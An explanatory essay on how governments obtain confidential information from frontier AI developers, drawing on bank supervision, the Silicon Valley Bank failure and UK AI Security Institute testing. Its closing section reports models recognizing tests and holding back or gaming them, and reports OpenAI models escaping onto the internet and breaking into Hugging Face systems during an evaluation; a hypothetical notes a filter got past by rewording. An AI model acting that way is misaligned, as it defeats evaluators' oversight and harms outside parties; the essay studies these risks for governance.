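# How confidential information from AI developers helps governments understand AI risks

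## What regulators can learn that the public cannot

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a fair amount about their models but also hold a great deal of non-public information, including detailed test results, security arrangements, plans for the next model, versions of the current model that do not refuse harmful requests, and what their staff know but have never written down. Britain, the United States, the European Union, China and California have tried in different ways to obtain some of this information, because officials who must judge how dangerous a model is would otherwise have to rely mostly on what its developer chooses to publish.

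Supervision is the most intrusive way for regulators to get confidential information. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay by Peter Wills for the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines supervision as the combination of two powers. Officials can demand non-public information from a firm outside any formal investigation, and they have discretion to respond by offering informal advice, requiring a change, delaying a product launch or beginning enforcement. The model comes from banking, where examiners read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels and look at new products before they reach the market. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two powers go together because an official who may ask for more than the standard form contains must already use discretion in choosing what to ask for.

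How much a government benefits from such powers depends on its state capacity, meaning its ability to obtain, check, interpret and use information about AI risks. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write that an office receiving company reports has to keep them secure, and that it needs staff who understand them, the money and legal authority to respond, and enough independence to respond impartially. They think governments still have to build most of this capacity. As a sign of how far behind regulators have been, they point to early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models (the general-purpose models beneath products like ChatGPT). Countries with larger AI industries do not necessarily have more capacity. Bullock (2026), a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, puts the funding of Britain's AI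 Security Institute at ten times that of its American counterpart, although most of the companies are American.

### Documents, models and people

Documents are the easiest thing to ask for. They include a developer's own risk assessments, its safety test results, its plans for protecting the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and descriptions of future training runs. How useful a document is depends on its detail. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a government database of frontier models and lists what developers could file about tests they have already run: the method, the scores, item-by-item results where possible, and the successful attempts to get round the safety measures, most of which an average score leaves out.

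Model access lets officials find things out for themselves. It ranges from ordinary queries to inspection of a model's internal workings. The LessWrong essay suggests a sensible rule of thumb, that supervisors will want whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on. This includes the reasoning text a model produces before answering, logs of its outputs with customers' identities removed, and safeguards-off models, which are versions with refusals and filters reduced or removed so that testers can measure what the model can do. The essay leaves out training algorithms on the grounds that supervisors would have little interest in them and companies guard them closely. Kolt and colleagues disagree at least in part, since they would have developers describe their training techniques to government.

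Governments also learn from what companies and their staff disclose. An incident report is a notice to a government that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm, or has acted without authorization. In interviews, officials can ask about things that no form covers, as bank examiners do when they ask managers how they got comfortable with a particular decision. Employees may also tell officials what their employer has not. But whistleblower law often protects only people who report a breach of the law, which is a poor fit for AI because dangerous conduct may be legal. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. They argue that releasing a model like it without warning would probably have been legal and might still have done serious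 harm. An employee who raised the alarm could have had no violation to report.

### Which facts go to government alone

A company's non-public information can also go to parties other than the government. Kolt and colleagues divide this information into three categories, each with its own recipients. Their appendix on cybersecurity shows who would receive particular items.

| What the developer reports | Examples from cybersecurity | Who receives it |
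|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training datasets; hardware, cloud providers and data centre locations for training runs; known vulnerabilities in the software used; whether the model is meant for offensive cyber operations | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of security tests; incidents in which a system found new vulnerabilities or entered a network illegally; evidence that it can find and exploit flaws, write malware or replicate itself | Government, other developers, independent experts |
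| Mitigations | Encryption, access controls, staff screening, auditing | Government, other developers, independent experts |

Kolt and colleagues propose deciding who receives information mainly by its commercial sensitivity, so more alarming facts would often reach more readers. Evidence that a model can write working malware would go to rival companies and outside academics, while only the government would learn the name of a cloud provider. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and two co-authors had posts there, so the scheme presumably reflects some sense of what a developer would agree to share. It also gives developers reasons to join. Under a principle of reciprocity, only companies that contribute information receive any, and competitors can receive reports without the name of the company that filed them. Government offices that can keep the names confidential would receive them.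 A developer could still restrict the most dangerous material to some parts of government.

Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. In their appendix on biosecurity, evaluations of a model's general skill in biology, including laboratory procedures, go only to government, while the results of tests for dangerous biological capabilities go to all three groups. A single test could easily fit both descriptions, and the paper gives no precise definition for deciding which category it belongs in.

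### From a question to an answer

To turn a right to information into an understanding of a risk, officials have to ask for the information, receive it, check it, interpret it and use it. A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong at each step. A developer has finished training a model but has not released it. A regulator wants to know whether the model could carry out an entire cyberattack on a company's network by itself, from finding a way in to taking the data.

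A regulator can only ask about a model if it knows the model exists, which is one argument for registration. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, counts registers of frontier models among the legal infrastructure that governments need to make and apply rules at all. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before public deployment. This is useful but may be late, since the developer could have been using the model internally for months. The regulator also has to ask precise questions. The same model reliably does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The question "Can it run an attack?" therefore has no single answer, and the regulator must specify the tools, computing power and number of attempts it is asking about.

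A regulator may receive little or no information from a developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that unclear wording in the reporting duty may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to hand over safety results may also deter some developers from testing rigorously. This is harder to detect, because a developer that says it has no such results may be telling the truth.

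Suppose, though, that the invented developer cooperates fully. The regulator can then compare three sources, and they differ a good deal.

Developers publish a system card to describe a model's tests and safeguards. An unreleased model may not have a card yet, so the public may have only its predecessor's. In the new card, the company might report that the model solved most of a set of hacking exercises and that it considers the risk acceptable with its safeguards in place. Readers learn the company's conclusion and roughly what kind of test it is based on.

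The internal report might record that the model completed the whole simulated attack in three runs out of twenty, all after engineers had given it better tools. Two testers might have written that longer runs would raise the success rate. The report might also show that simple rewording got past a filter built to block such requests. These details are far more useful than what the public sees, but the company still chose the tests and wrote the report.

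Regulators can test a model directly by having their own staff run it, with safeguards off, against networks that the staff built and the developer has never seen. The staff might succeed in nine of twenty attempts. They might also fail every time because they are less practised than the company's engineers at getting the most out of the model, and the result would then reflect their skill more than the model's ability. Test runs also cannot show who at the company can copy the weights, or whether the company is already using the model internally.

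Regulators check this information largely by comparing these sources with one another. If one source gives a figure of three in twenty and another gives nine in twenty, they have reason to ask again. Kolt and colleagues note that developers may misreport by accident or on purpose. Even an honest company has to select what it shares, because there is far too much material for officials to read. According to the LessWrong essay, this dependence on the company's own selection is a lasting weakness of supervision.

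Interpreting this information is harder. According to the LessWrong essay, bank supervisors have Value at Risk, a standard estimate of possible losses, and nuclear regulators have core damage frequency, but frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety. Someone has to work out how closely the test networks resemble those of a hospital or power company, and whether a competent criminal could already do as much without the model. Cybersecurity agencies have most of the expertise to judge this, which is why Kolt and colleagues suggest sending such reports directly to them instead of to one central AI office.

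What the regulator can do with the answer depends on its powers. It might press the company to repair the filter, or delay the release so that institutions whose failure would endanger people have time to prepare. A body without those powers can pass the finding on or keep it for whoever writes the rules later.

### Learning before the rules exist

The hypothetical regulator could do nearly all of this without any law limiting how capable a model may be, which is close to the situation Wills has in mind. He argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, so a legislature that acts now may constrain the wrong thing. But if it waits, the government will have few people who understand the industry when it needs them. Supervision would avoid both problems, because officials would build expertise now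 by reading documents, observing meetings and questioning staff, and would use heavier powers only if evidence of serious risk appeared.

Under this arrangement, the law would prohibit companies from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. At first, supervisors might do little more than pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. Later they could delay deployments, require modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Throughout, they would learn about each company's unannounced advances and see how it used its own AI tools.

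In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills recommends supervising an industry only if three conditions hold: no other approach to regulation can achieve the objective, the objective matters more than the risks of giving public servants so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. The risks he identifies include arbitrary decisions, regulatory capture (the tendency of a regulator to serve the firms it oversees), uncertainty among companies about how to comply, and a new target for hackers. He concludes that frontier developers warrant supervision.

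The requirement that supervision could work is somewhat circular, because it presupposes competent supervisors, and a large part of the case for starting early is that governments do not yet have enough of them. Starting small, as Wills proposes, eases this problem but raises the question of why a small start needs discretion at all. Winter and Bullock also want governments to build expertise early, but they would begin with reporting duties, publication duties and whistleblower protection, and add audits later. If those measures are enough, supervision is unnecessary by Wills's own test. The LessWrong essay offers the best argument for his side, which is that a more predictable reporting form is easier for a company to satisfy while ignoring its purpose, and only officials who can ask for anything are hard to game. But the essay is unsure whether AI shares the features of finance that make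 gaming such a problem there. It also warns that intensive supervision of banks and nuclear plants may result partly from politics as well as from good design.

Some people will dislike even the modest version. Bullock concedes that a libertarian would worry that a government better able to regulate will do so where it doesn't need to, and he does not claim that abuse is impossible.

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan make a different argument for the value of information. They describe reducing uncertainty and disagreement about the risks as "arguably the chief task, at least for now" of frontier AI regulation. They mainly propose that the law apply to large developers as companies, and depend much less on the features of particular models or on how people use them. For example, it could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion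 a year on AI research and development.

They argue that a threshold based on training computation can miss capable models, so a government might not hear about them. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. The kind of trigger Wills mentions has the same weakness. A law triggered by dangerous capabilities would be worse in one respect, because it would give developers a reason not to look for them. Some dangers also don't come from any single model, such as a stolen algorithm, a badly vetted employee, or several systems that are harmless apart but risky together. A duty on the company can cover all of these. It could require the company to regularly disclose any major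 new capability in anything it is training, storing or deploying. This would cover the unreleased model in the invented case, without any argument about whether the model counted as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would miss smaller firms if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they say they have no very good answer for regulating those firms.

### Publish it, or report it in confidence

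Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether such disclosures should go to the public, to government or to someone else. One view is that publication serves understanding better. Winter and Bullock, who favour disclosing both publicly and to government, give the main argument for it: academics, civil society groups, independent researchers and industry bodies can all examine a published document, and together they can put far more effort into it than an agency can. If the developer in the invented case published its internal report, an outside security researcher might see at once that the test networks were unrealistically easy, which an understaffed regulator might never notice. Outsiders also have little way to tell whether supervisors are too lenient, because supervisors secure cooperation partly by promising confidentiality, as the LessWrong essay explains.

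Some facts are too sensitive to publish. Kolt and colleagues include known vulnerabilities in the software a company uses to build its models among the information to be shared only with governments. Publishing these would help attackers. Forcing companies to reveal trade secrets would also harm innovation. Public disclosure rules can also be less detailed. Winter and Bullock compare the EU's Code of Practice, under which some documents go confidentially to the regulator, with the transparency laws of California and New York, which require much less, mainly that companies publish their safety policies.

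This reply is strong for working attack methods but weaker for much else that companies would like to keep private. Kolt and colleagues list damage to a developer's reputation among the obstacles to reporting, but a developer's wish to avoid that damage is not in itself a reason for the public to accept confidentiality. It therefore matters a lot who decides what stays confidential, and how finely they sort the material. McKernon and colleagues would keep most of their register confidential but publish enough for a business to verify that the model it is buying is registered. In the invented case, the regulator could publish the success rate, disclose the filter's failure once the company had repaired it, and keep the transcripts of the attacks confidential.

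## Bank supervision as a precedent

Bank examiners keep most of what they learn confidential, and have done so for long enough that economists can study whether this kind of supervision makes banks safer. Banking is therefore a good place to test the case for supervising AI developers. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes examiners' daily work, using internal staffing records and interviews with the researchers' co-workers. The researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the US central bank, which in early 2016 supervised twelve of the sixteen financial firms that the Federal Reserve considered largest and most complex. The paper leaves open whether the supervision works.

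### What examiners do

Each of these firms has its own team of supervisors. In 2014 the teams had 12 people on average, and ranged from 8 to 21. An average of about nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, worked alongside each team. The head of the team deals with the bank's chief executive and board, while other members deal with the finance chief, the managers of each line of business and the internal auditors.

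Examiners may ask for any report or data the bank produces. They routinely receive daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. They are most interested in the reports written for senior managers and the board, because these show what information the decision-makers had. No team can read everything closely, so examiners mostly look for changes and raise them in meetings. They often ask several people at the bank the same question, since inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble.

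When something worries supervisors, they investigate further. In a target examination, which concentrates on one subject, the team requests information, writes down the questions it wants to answer, sometimes tests individual transactions, discusses the results with the bank and sends a formal report. This can be slow, so teams often prefer a less formal inquiry that involves much the same work. In 2014, formal examinations of single firms took up only about 13 percent of staff time on the largest firms, while routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took up about 60 percent.

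Much of bank supervision concerns how banks manage their own risks. The Federal Reserve holds each bank responsible for finding and controlling its risks, and examiners check that its methods for doing so are sound. An AI supervisor who copied this approach would start by examining how a developer decides that a model is safe to use, and would repeat the developer's tests only when a result looked surprising or the documentation looked inadequate.

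The public sees very little of what bank examiners find. Eisenbach and colleagues report that between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms in the New York district received about 1,340 "matters requiring attention", which tell a bank to fix a problem within a reasonable time. They also received about 160 notices that required immediate action. More serious measures were rarer, with about 20 confidential agreements and about 20 formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders. The Federal Reserve generally publishes only the formal actions, which made up just over 1% of the total.

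One reason for this secrecy, as economists at the New York Fed explain, is that supervision relies heavily on banks' confidential information. Another reason, specific to banking, is that depositors who hear that an examiner doubts their bank may withdraw their money, which could cause the failure the warning was meant to prevent. AI developers have no depositors, so secrecy about their weaknesses has to rest on other grounds, such as trade secrets or the danger of helping attackers.

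Examiners also learn by comparing banks. In a horizontal examination, they ask several banks the same questions about one subject. Suppose one bank assumes that nearly all its depositors would stay in a crisis, while five similar banks assume that many would leave. The first bank's assumption might look sensible on its own, but an examiner who had seen all six would know to ask why it differs. The New York Fed reorganized its supervision in 2011, partly to give more weight to such comparisons after the financial crisis. By 2016 the Federal Reserve's annual review of how banks plan their capital (the funds that absorb losses) covered 33 firms.

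### Evidence that closer supervision reduces risk

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because examiners spend more time on risky banks, so a simple comparison could make supervision look harmful even if it helps. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) gets around this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. Examiners in each of the twelve districts give extra attention to its largest banks, so a bank large enough to get that attention in one district might not get it in another.

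They used records of examiners' hours to confirm that the top-ranked banks in a district receive more attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. They then matched these banks with banks elsewhere that ranked lower in their own districts but were similar in size, share of local deposits, organizational complexity, mix of lending and other characteristics.

The more closely supervised banks were safer. Their share of bad loans was roughly 15 to 25 percent lower than that of the matched banks, and their earnings were steadier. The difference in risk grew during downturns, when bank failures do the most harm. In the 2019 revision of the paper, Hirtle and colleagues associate a 20 percent increase in supervisory hours with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility.

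Hirtle and colleagues found no sign that the safer banks were less profitable or grew significantly more slowly. The effect on shareholders is less settled. In a 2016 blog post, they reported that lower risk came with correspondingly lower stock returns, but in the 2019 revision of their paper they found no meaningful difference in returns. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2020.

This is decent evidence, but it has limits. The three economists work for the New York Fed, which has an interest in the answer. They acknowledge that they may not have fully accounted for differences in local competition or in the value of a bank's franchise, and that they cannot observe how good the supervision was. But research using other methods supports the same conclusion. The economists cite two 2017 studies suggesting that banks became riskier and less profitable after nearby supervisory offices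 closed. The New York Fed also describes work by Delis and colleagues in which bank risk fell after public enforcement actions.

The main difficulty in applying the study to AI is that it measures supervisory attention as a whole. Examiners might spend their time reading reports, passing on good practice from other banks or pressing managers to make changes. Hirtle and colleagues say their method cannot show which of these made the banks safer. One mechanism they find plausible is that supervision gives a bank's own risk managers more influence over their colleagues. If so, part of the benefit comes from supervisors asking questions, regardless of what the government learns from the answers.

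### What went wrong at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many clients backed by venture capital, grew from $71 billion in assets to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its depositors' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold securities and planned to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

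The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review in April of its own role in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, wrote in a covering letter that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". The review lists 31 supervisory findings that were still open when the bank failed. Open findings are normal at large banks, and the less urgent kind usually takes more than a year to close. But SVB had triple the average number for comparable banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

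Examiners were slow to see the danger. Through 2021 they rated the bank "strong" on liquidity, its ability to pay out money when customers ask for it. They relied on simple measures that made its growing deposits look reassuring, and one person typically covered liquidity, interest-rate risk and investments together. After the bank passed $100 billion in assets, it moved to a supervision program for larger banks. According to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, the new team brought in specialists and used questions designed for comparing large banks. The team's first major examination, which began in August 2021, found basic weaknesses in every area it covered.

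That November the team issued six findings on liquidity. In one, the Federal Reserve told the bank that its improvement plan gave too little priority to several tasks, including its plan for raising cash in an emergency. The team also considered lowering the bank's governance rating. Officials in Washington let it postpone the rating to gather more support for a downgrade, which it did not issue until August 2022. In the meantime, it sent three urgent findings about the bank's board, risk management and internal audit. The Federal Reserve began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed, according to News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

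The delay over interest rates was worse. Examiners noted deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. In January 2023 they discussed a downgrade. *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, also refers to a meeting with the Federal Reserve's governing board about the effects of rising rates, where this bank was specifically mentioned. The meeting took place on 14 February, 24 days before the bank failed.

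Supervisors had stronger tools. They could have recommended an enforcement action that limited the risks the bank took, required more reporting to its board or brought in an outside reviewer while the bank fixed its problems. Staff told the reviewers they had hesitated because they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one, although no written policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect a formal agreement about its computer systems, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes their approach as "too deliberative". The Federal Reserve's supervision staff also shrank by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

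The examiners had collected most of the important facts but had not yet seen how they fitted together. Of the 31 open findings, six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest-rate risk, while about fifteen concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. When officials lowered the governance rating in August 2022, they agreed that the bank's safety did not appear to be under threat. More access would not have solved this problem. Examiners needed to understand sooner the combined risk from the bank's deposits and securities, and their superiors needed to be willing to act before they had complete proof.

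The reason for the delay is still disputed. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes a new inquiry led by an outside firm, Starling, and calls the 2023 review rushed and limited in scope. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, announced the inquiry in March 2026 and called the case "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appears to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who oversaw the loosening of bank rules in 2019. In July, another letter published by the committee asked the Federal Reserve's inspector general to examine whether the inquiry broke any rules or wasted public money. The supervisory letters are now public, so the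 sequence of findings is better established than the reasons officials moved slowly.

### Regulatory capture and its remedies

Examiners may also go easy on a bank because of capture, which takes two main forms. Material capture works through money, above all the hope of a better-paid job at the firm one oversees. Cultural capture is harder to spot, because officials who spend years among the staff of a prestigious firm may come to share their view of what is reasonable without receiving anything. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners treated strong profits as making up for weak controls, roughly as a confident bank would. That doesn't prove capture, since inexperienced or cautious examiners could make the same mistake.

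Wills considers the risk particularly acute where firms can pay far more than government, as AI developers can. His full article on supervision lists eight remedies:

- moving supervisors between firms at least every five years
- basing them away from the firm's offices
- making them wait several years before they can work for a firm they supervised
- examining the same issue across several firms
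- dividing responsibility among overlapping agencies
- having other organizations review the supervisors' work
- hiring people with different intellectual backgrounds
- appointing a devil's advocate

The Federal Reserve already used some of these measures. It required the heads of its supervisory teams to rotate at least every five years, and at the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed they had stayed about 2.3 years on average. Teams there had also begun moving out of the banks, which better remote access to the banks' systems made easier. Eisenbach and colleagues show that the share of the teams' hours spent on site fell to about 55 percent in 2014, from roughly 90 percent in the preceding decade.

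Silicon Valley Bank is mixed evidence for several of the remedies. Bringing in a new team clearly helped, since it found in one examination what its predecessors had missed for years. But the team had inherited a satisfactory rating and was reluctant to overturn it within seven months without more work. The bank failed despite having both a state and a federal supervisor. Oversight of the supervisors did not prevent the failure either. Staff in Washington graded the San Francisco branch's supervision every year, and for 2022 they rated its program for large banks "strong".

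Some of the remedies would also be harder to apply to AI. A bank examiner who cannot join a bank they supervised still has many other possible employers. If only about five companies do frontier work, a waiting period that covered all of them would close off much of the specialist job market, which might deter good candidates from joining the government. Rotating examiners among five firms would be simple to organize, but an examiner who had previously examined a direct competitor would know its secrets.

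None of the eight remedies deals well with pressure from above. Banking Dive reported that in June 2026 several Democratic senators asked Bowman about a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Federal Reserve had sidelined examiners after bank executives complained about them. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee, the senators treat this as a matter to investigate, and the allegation may turn out to be wrong. If it is right, even examiners who are entirely independent of the bank could learn that it is unwise to be tough.

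### How well the comparison fits AI

The case for giving each AI developer a permanent team of supervisors rests largely on AI's similarities to banking. In both industries, the firms are few and could do great harm, so intensive supervision is affordable and probably worth the money. The largest firms supervised by the New York Fed had about 21 supervisors each, including risk specialists. At that rate, five frontier developers would need about 105 people, which is a lot of AI experts for a government to hire but few relative to the size of the industry.

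Supervision also suits dangers that grow quickly, which examinations at fixed dates can miss. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed within two days of its announcement. AI companies now concentrate much of their testing around the release of a new model, but some of the worst risks may come earlier, when someone steals an unreleased model or the company uses it to help build the next one. A supervisor who hears from the company every week might notice problems that one who arrives shortly before a launch would miss.

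Bank supervision is a weaker precedent for AI because there are no agreed measures of AI risk. Supporters of AI supervision reply that flexible judgment is more valuable without such measures. This is a fair argument against detailed rules, but a weaker argument that supervisors could act on their judgment. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had established measures and a great deal of evidence, and they still waited for more. An official who wanted to hold back a valuable AI model would have much less to support the decision, and the developer would surely object on those grounds.

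Agreed measures can also mislead. Silicon Valley Bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, without reducing the actual risk. A developer could similarly replace a dangerous-capability test with an easier one, which would improve the published score without changing the model's capabilities. Officials who could see both tests and ask why the company had switched would have a good chance of catching this, even without an agreed standard of safety.

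Another difference is that Hirtle and colleagues estimate what supervision adds in an industry that already has binding rules, while Wills wants AI supervision to begin before most of the rules exist. No study of banks can show how well that would work. The bank evidence does offer his proposal some support. Eisenbach and colleagues write that what examiners learn about industry practice helps the Federal Reserve draft better rules and notice new products that may need them. They don't measure how often this happens, but a government new to AI would hope to learn in the same way.

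A supervisor of AI developers could also compare companies, as bank supervisors do, though in a more limited way. It could run the same simulated cyberattack on all five developers' models, and if one company's safeguards failed where the other four held, it could ask that company why. But an average across five developers would not be meaningful, and a practice that all five share could be wrong.

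## The UK AI Security Institute's testing agreements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, answer a question or postpone a release, but developers let it test many of the most capable models before the public can use them.

At the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* reports that in May 2024 MPs raised concern at suggestions that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Bad publicity was about the only penalty available for refusing, and the MPs asked the next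 government to name any developer that had done so and to report its reasons.

Access had improved by July 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The institute had also tested Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model known for finding software vulnerabilities, at a time when EU officials could not. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times by May 2026 without getting as far as discussing access. The EU had an AI law and Britain did not, so having a law was not enough to get access to a model.

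Developers also benefit from the testing agreements. Whittaker explains in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that they were working voluntarily with AISI and its American counterpart to evaluate and strengthen their safeguards. A company that takes part has skilled people attack its model before criminals do, and it can tell customers that a government has examined the product. It also risks fairly little, since the institute cannot block a release. In an April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that the institute's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions, and that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use.

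The institute always needs a company's goodwill to get access to the company's next model, so it has a reason to go easy on the firms it studies. But there is no sign that it has softened a finding.

### What each level of access makes testable

Whittaker notes that AISI's 2025 account of this work highlighted the "deep system access" developers provided. Each further level of access lets testers answer questions they could not answer before.

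Testers who send ordinary queries use the model as a customer would, with all its safeguards in place. They can measure how often it refuses dangerous requests and how long a skilled person needs to get round the refusals. But if the model refuses to attack a network, they can't tell from the refusal alone whether it is incapable of the attack or is highly capable and was trained by its developer to refuse.

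Testing a version of a model without safeguards helps show whether the model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards block it. Suppose a model completes none of twenty hacking exercises with its safeguards on and twelve with them off. The public then depends entirely on the safeguards for protection, so officials should ask how hard they are to bypass and how well the company protects the model's weights from theft. If the model completes none even with the safeguards off, those questions are much less urgent.

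Reasoning traces, the text a model produces before it answers, help testers explain a score. A model might fail an exercise because the task was too hard, a tool broke or time ran out. Testers who can read the trace can often tell which of these happened, and can fix a broken tool. They can also look for signs that the model treated the exercise as a possible test. Traces are imperfect evidence, because they may omit something that influenced the answer.

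Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples. Testers can use it to find out how easily someone could remove a model's refusals. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify, and for closed models that might be stolen. Fine-tuning can also reveal hidden abilities. If a model fails a type of task, then succeeds after training on a handful of worked solutions, it probably had most of the necessary skill already.

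The deepest level of access covers a model's weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Researchers can look for patterns in the activations that accompany behaviour such as detecting a test or classifying a statement as false. They can then suppress a pattern and rerun the test to see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods are still immature, and a pattern that seems to represent one thing may partly represent another.

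Deeper access also makes the government a more attractive target for thieves. When OpenAI offered the European Commission access to a cybersecurity model in May 2026, a journalist asked how officials would protect it. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. Developers have good reason to want those details when deciding how much to share with a government.

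### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI's best-known results come from a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers build for a model to attack. Completing the attack takes 32 steps. The institute reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 in three of ten attempts, and in May that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model had done so in six of ten.

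Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three successes in ten, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model at the bottom of that range would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times in ten, and a model at the top would have the same chance of succeeding three or fewer times. For six successes in ten, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

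| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 (April 2026) | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 (May 2026) | 60% | 26–88% |

The April and May intervals overlap a great deal. This doesn't prove that the two rates are the same, but comparing them directly is also inconclusive. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The institute would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version to reliably detect a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

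Ten attempts were enough to show that the model could complete the attack. If its true success rate were 1%, it would succeed three or more times in ten only about once in 9,000 such tests. This may be the more important finding for national security, because an attacker can keep trying. Even at a 7% success rate, ten independent attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and at 30% the chance would be about 97%. Real attackers may succeed less often, because a failed attempt can alert a network's defenders, who can then close off the route.

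A government should be more careful when a model fails the test, because a model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 31%. Testers can learn more from each attempt by recording how many steps the model completed, since a model that usually stops at step 30 is far closer to success than one that stops at step three. None of these calculations measure how closely the cyber range resembles a real company's network.

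### What repeated testing added

Because developers kept supplying models, AISI could estimate how quickly the models' abilities were growing. It measured the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete on their own, defined roughly as the time a human expert would need. AISI first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that, with newer models, the estimate had fallen to under five months by February 2026. AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months in the analysis it published in May, and found that two later models had exceeded both trends.

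If models can complete one-hour tasks today, a doubling time of eight months means they would complete tasks of nearly three hours after one year and about 8 hours after two. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they would complete tasks of nearly six hours after one year and about 34 hours after two. A ministry deciding how soon hospitals need better defences would plan quite differently under the second estimate.

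This knowledge required comparable measurements of many models, much like the comparisons examiners make between banks. No single test could have produced it, however deep the access. Testing before release adds a few weeks or months of warning, which matters more when the doubling time is under five months.

The trend is less certain than the doubling times suggest. Two models above the trend line might mark the start of faster progress, or they might be unusually strong models that others will take a while to match. Testers also get better at their work, and if they give newer models better tools or more computing power, some of the measured growth will come from those changes. Once models can finish the longest tasks in the collection, the institute has to build longer ones before it can measure further progress.

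### When a model recognizes the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. A capable model may detect a test from the lack of ordinary users on the network, an obviously invented company name or suspiciously tidy files, and may then behave differently.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, the effect on the results depends on what the testers want to learn. If they want to know whether it would break rules when unsupervised, it may behave well only because it expects someone to be watching. If they want to know what it can do, it might hold back, for instance because its training has taught it to avoid looking dangerous. It might also try to pass the test in an unintended way. eWeek reports that during a cyber evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped onto the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face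 while looking for the benchmark's solutions.
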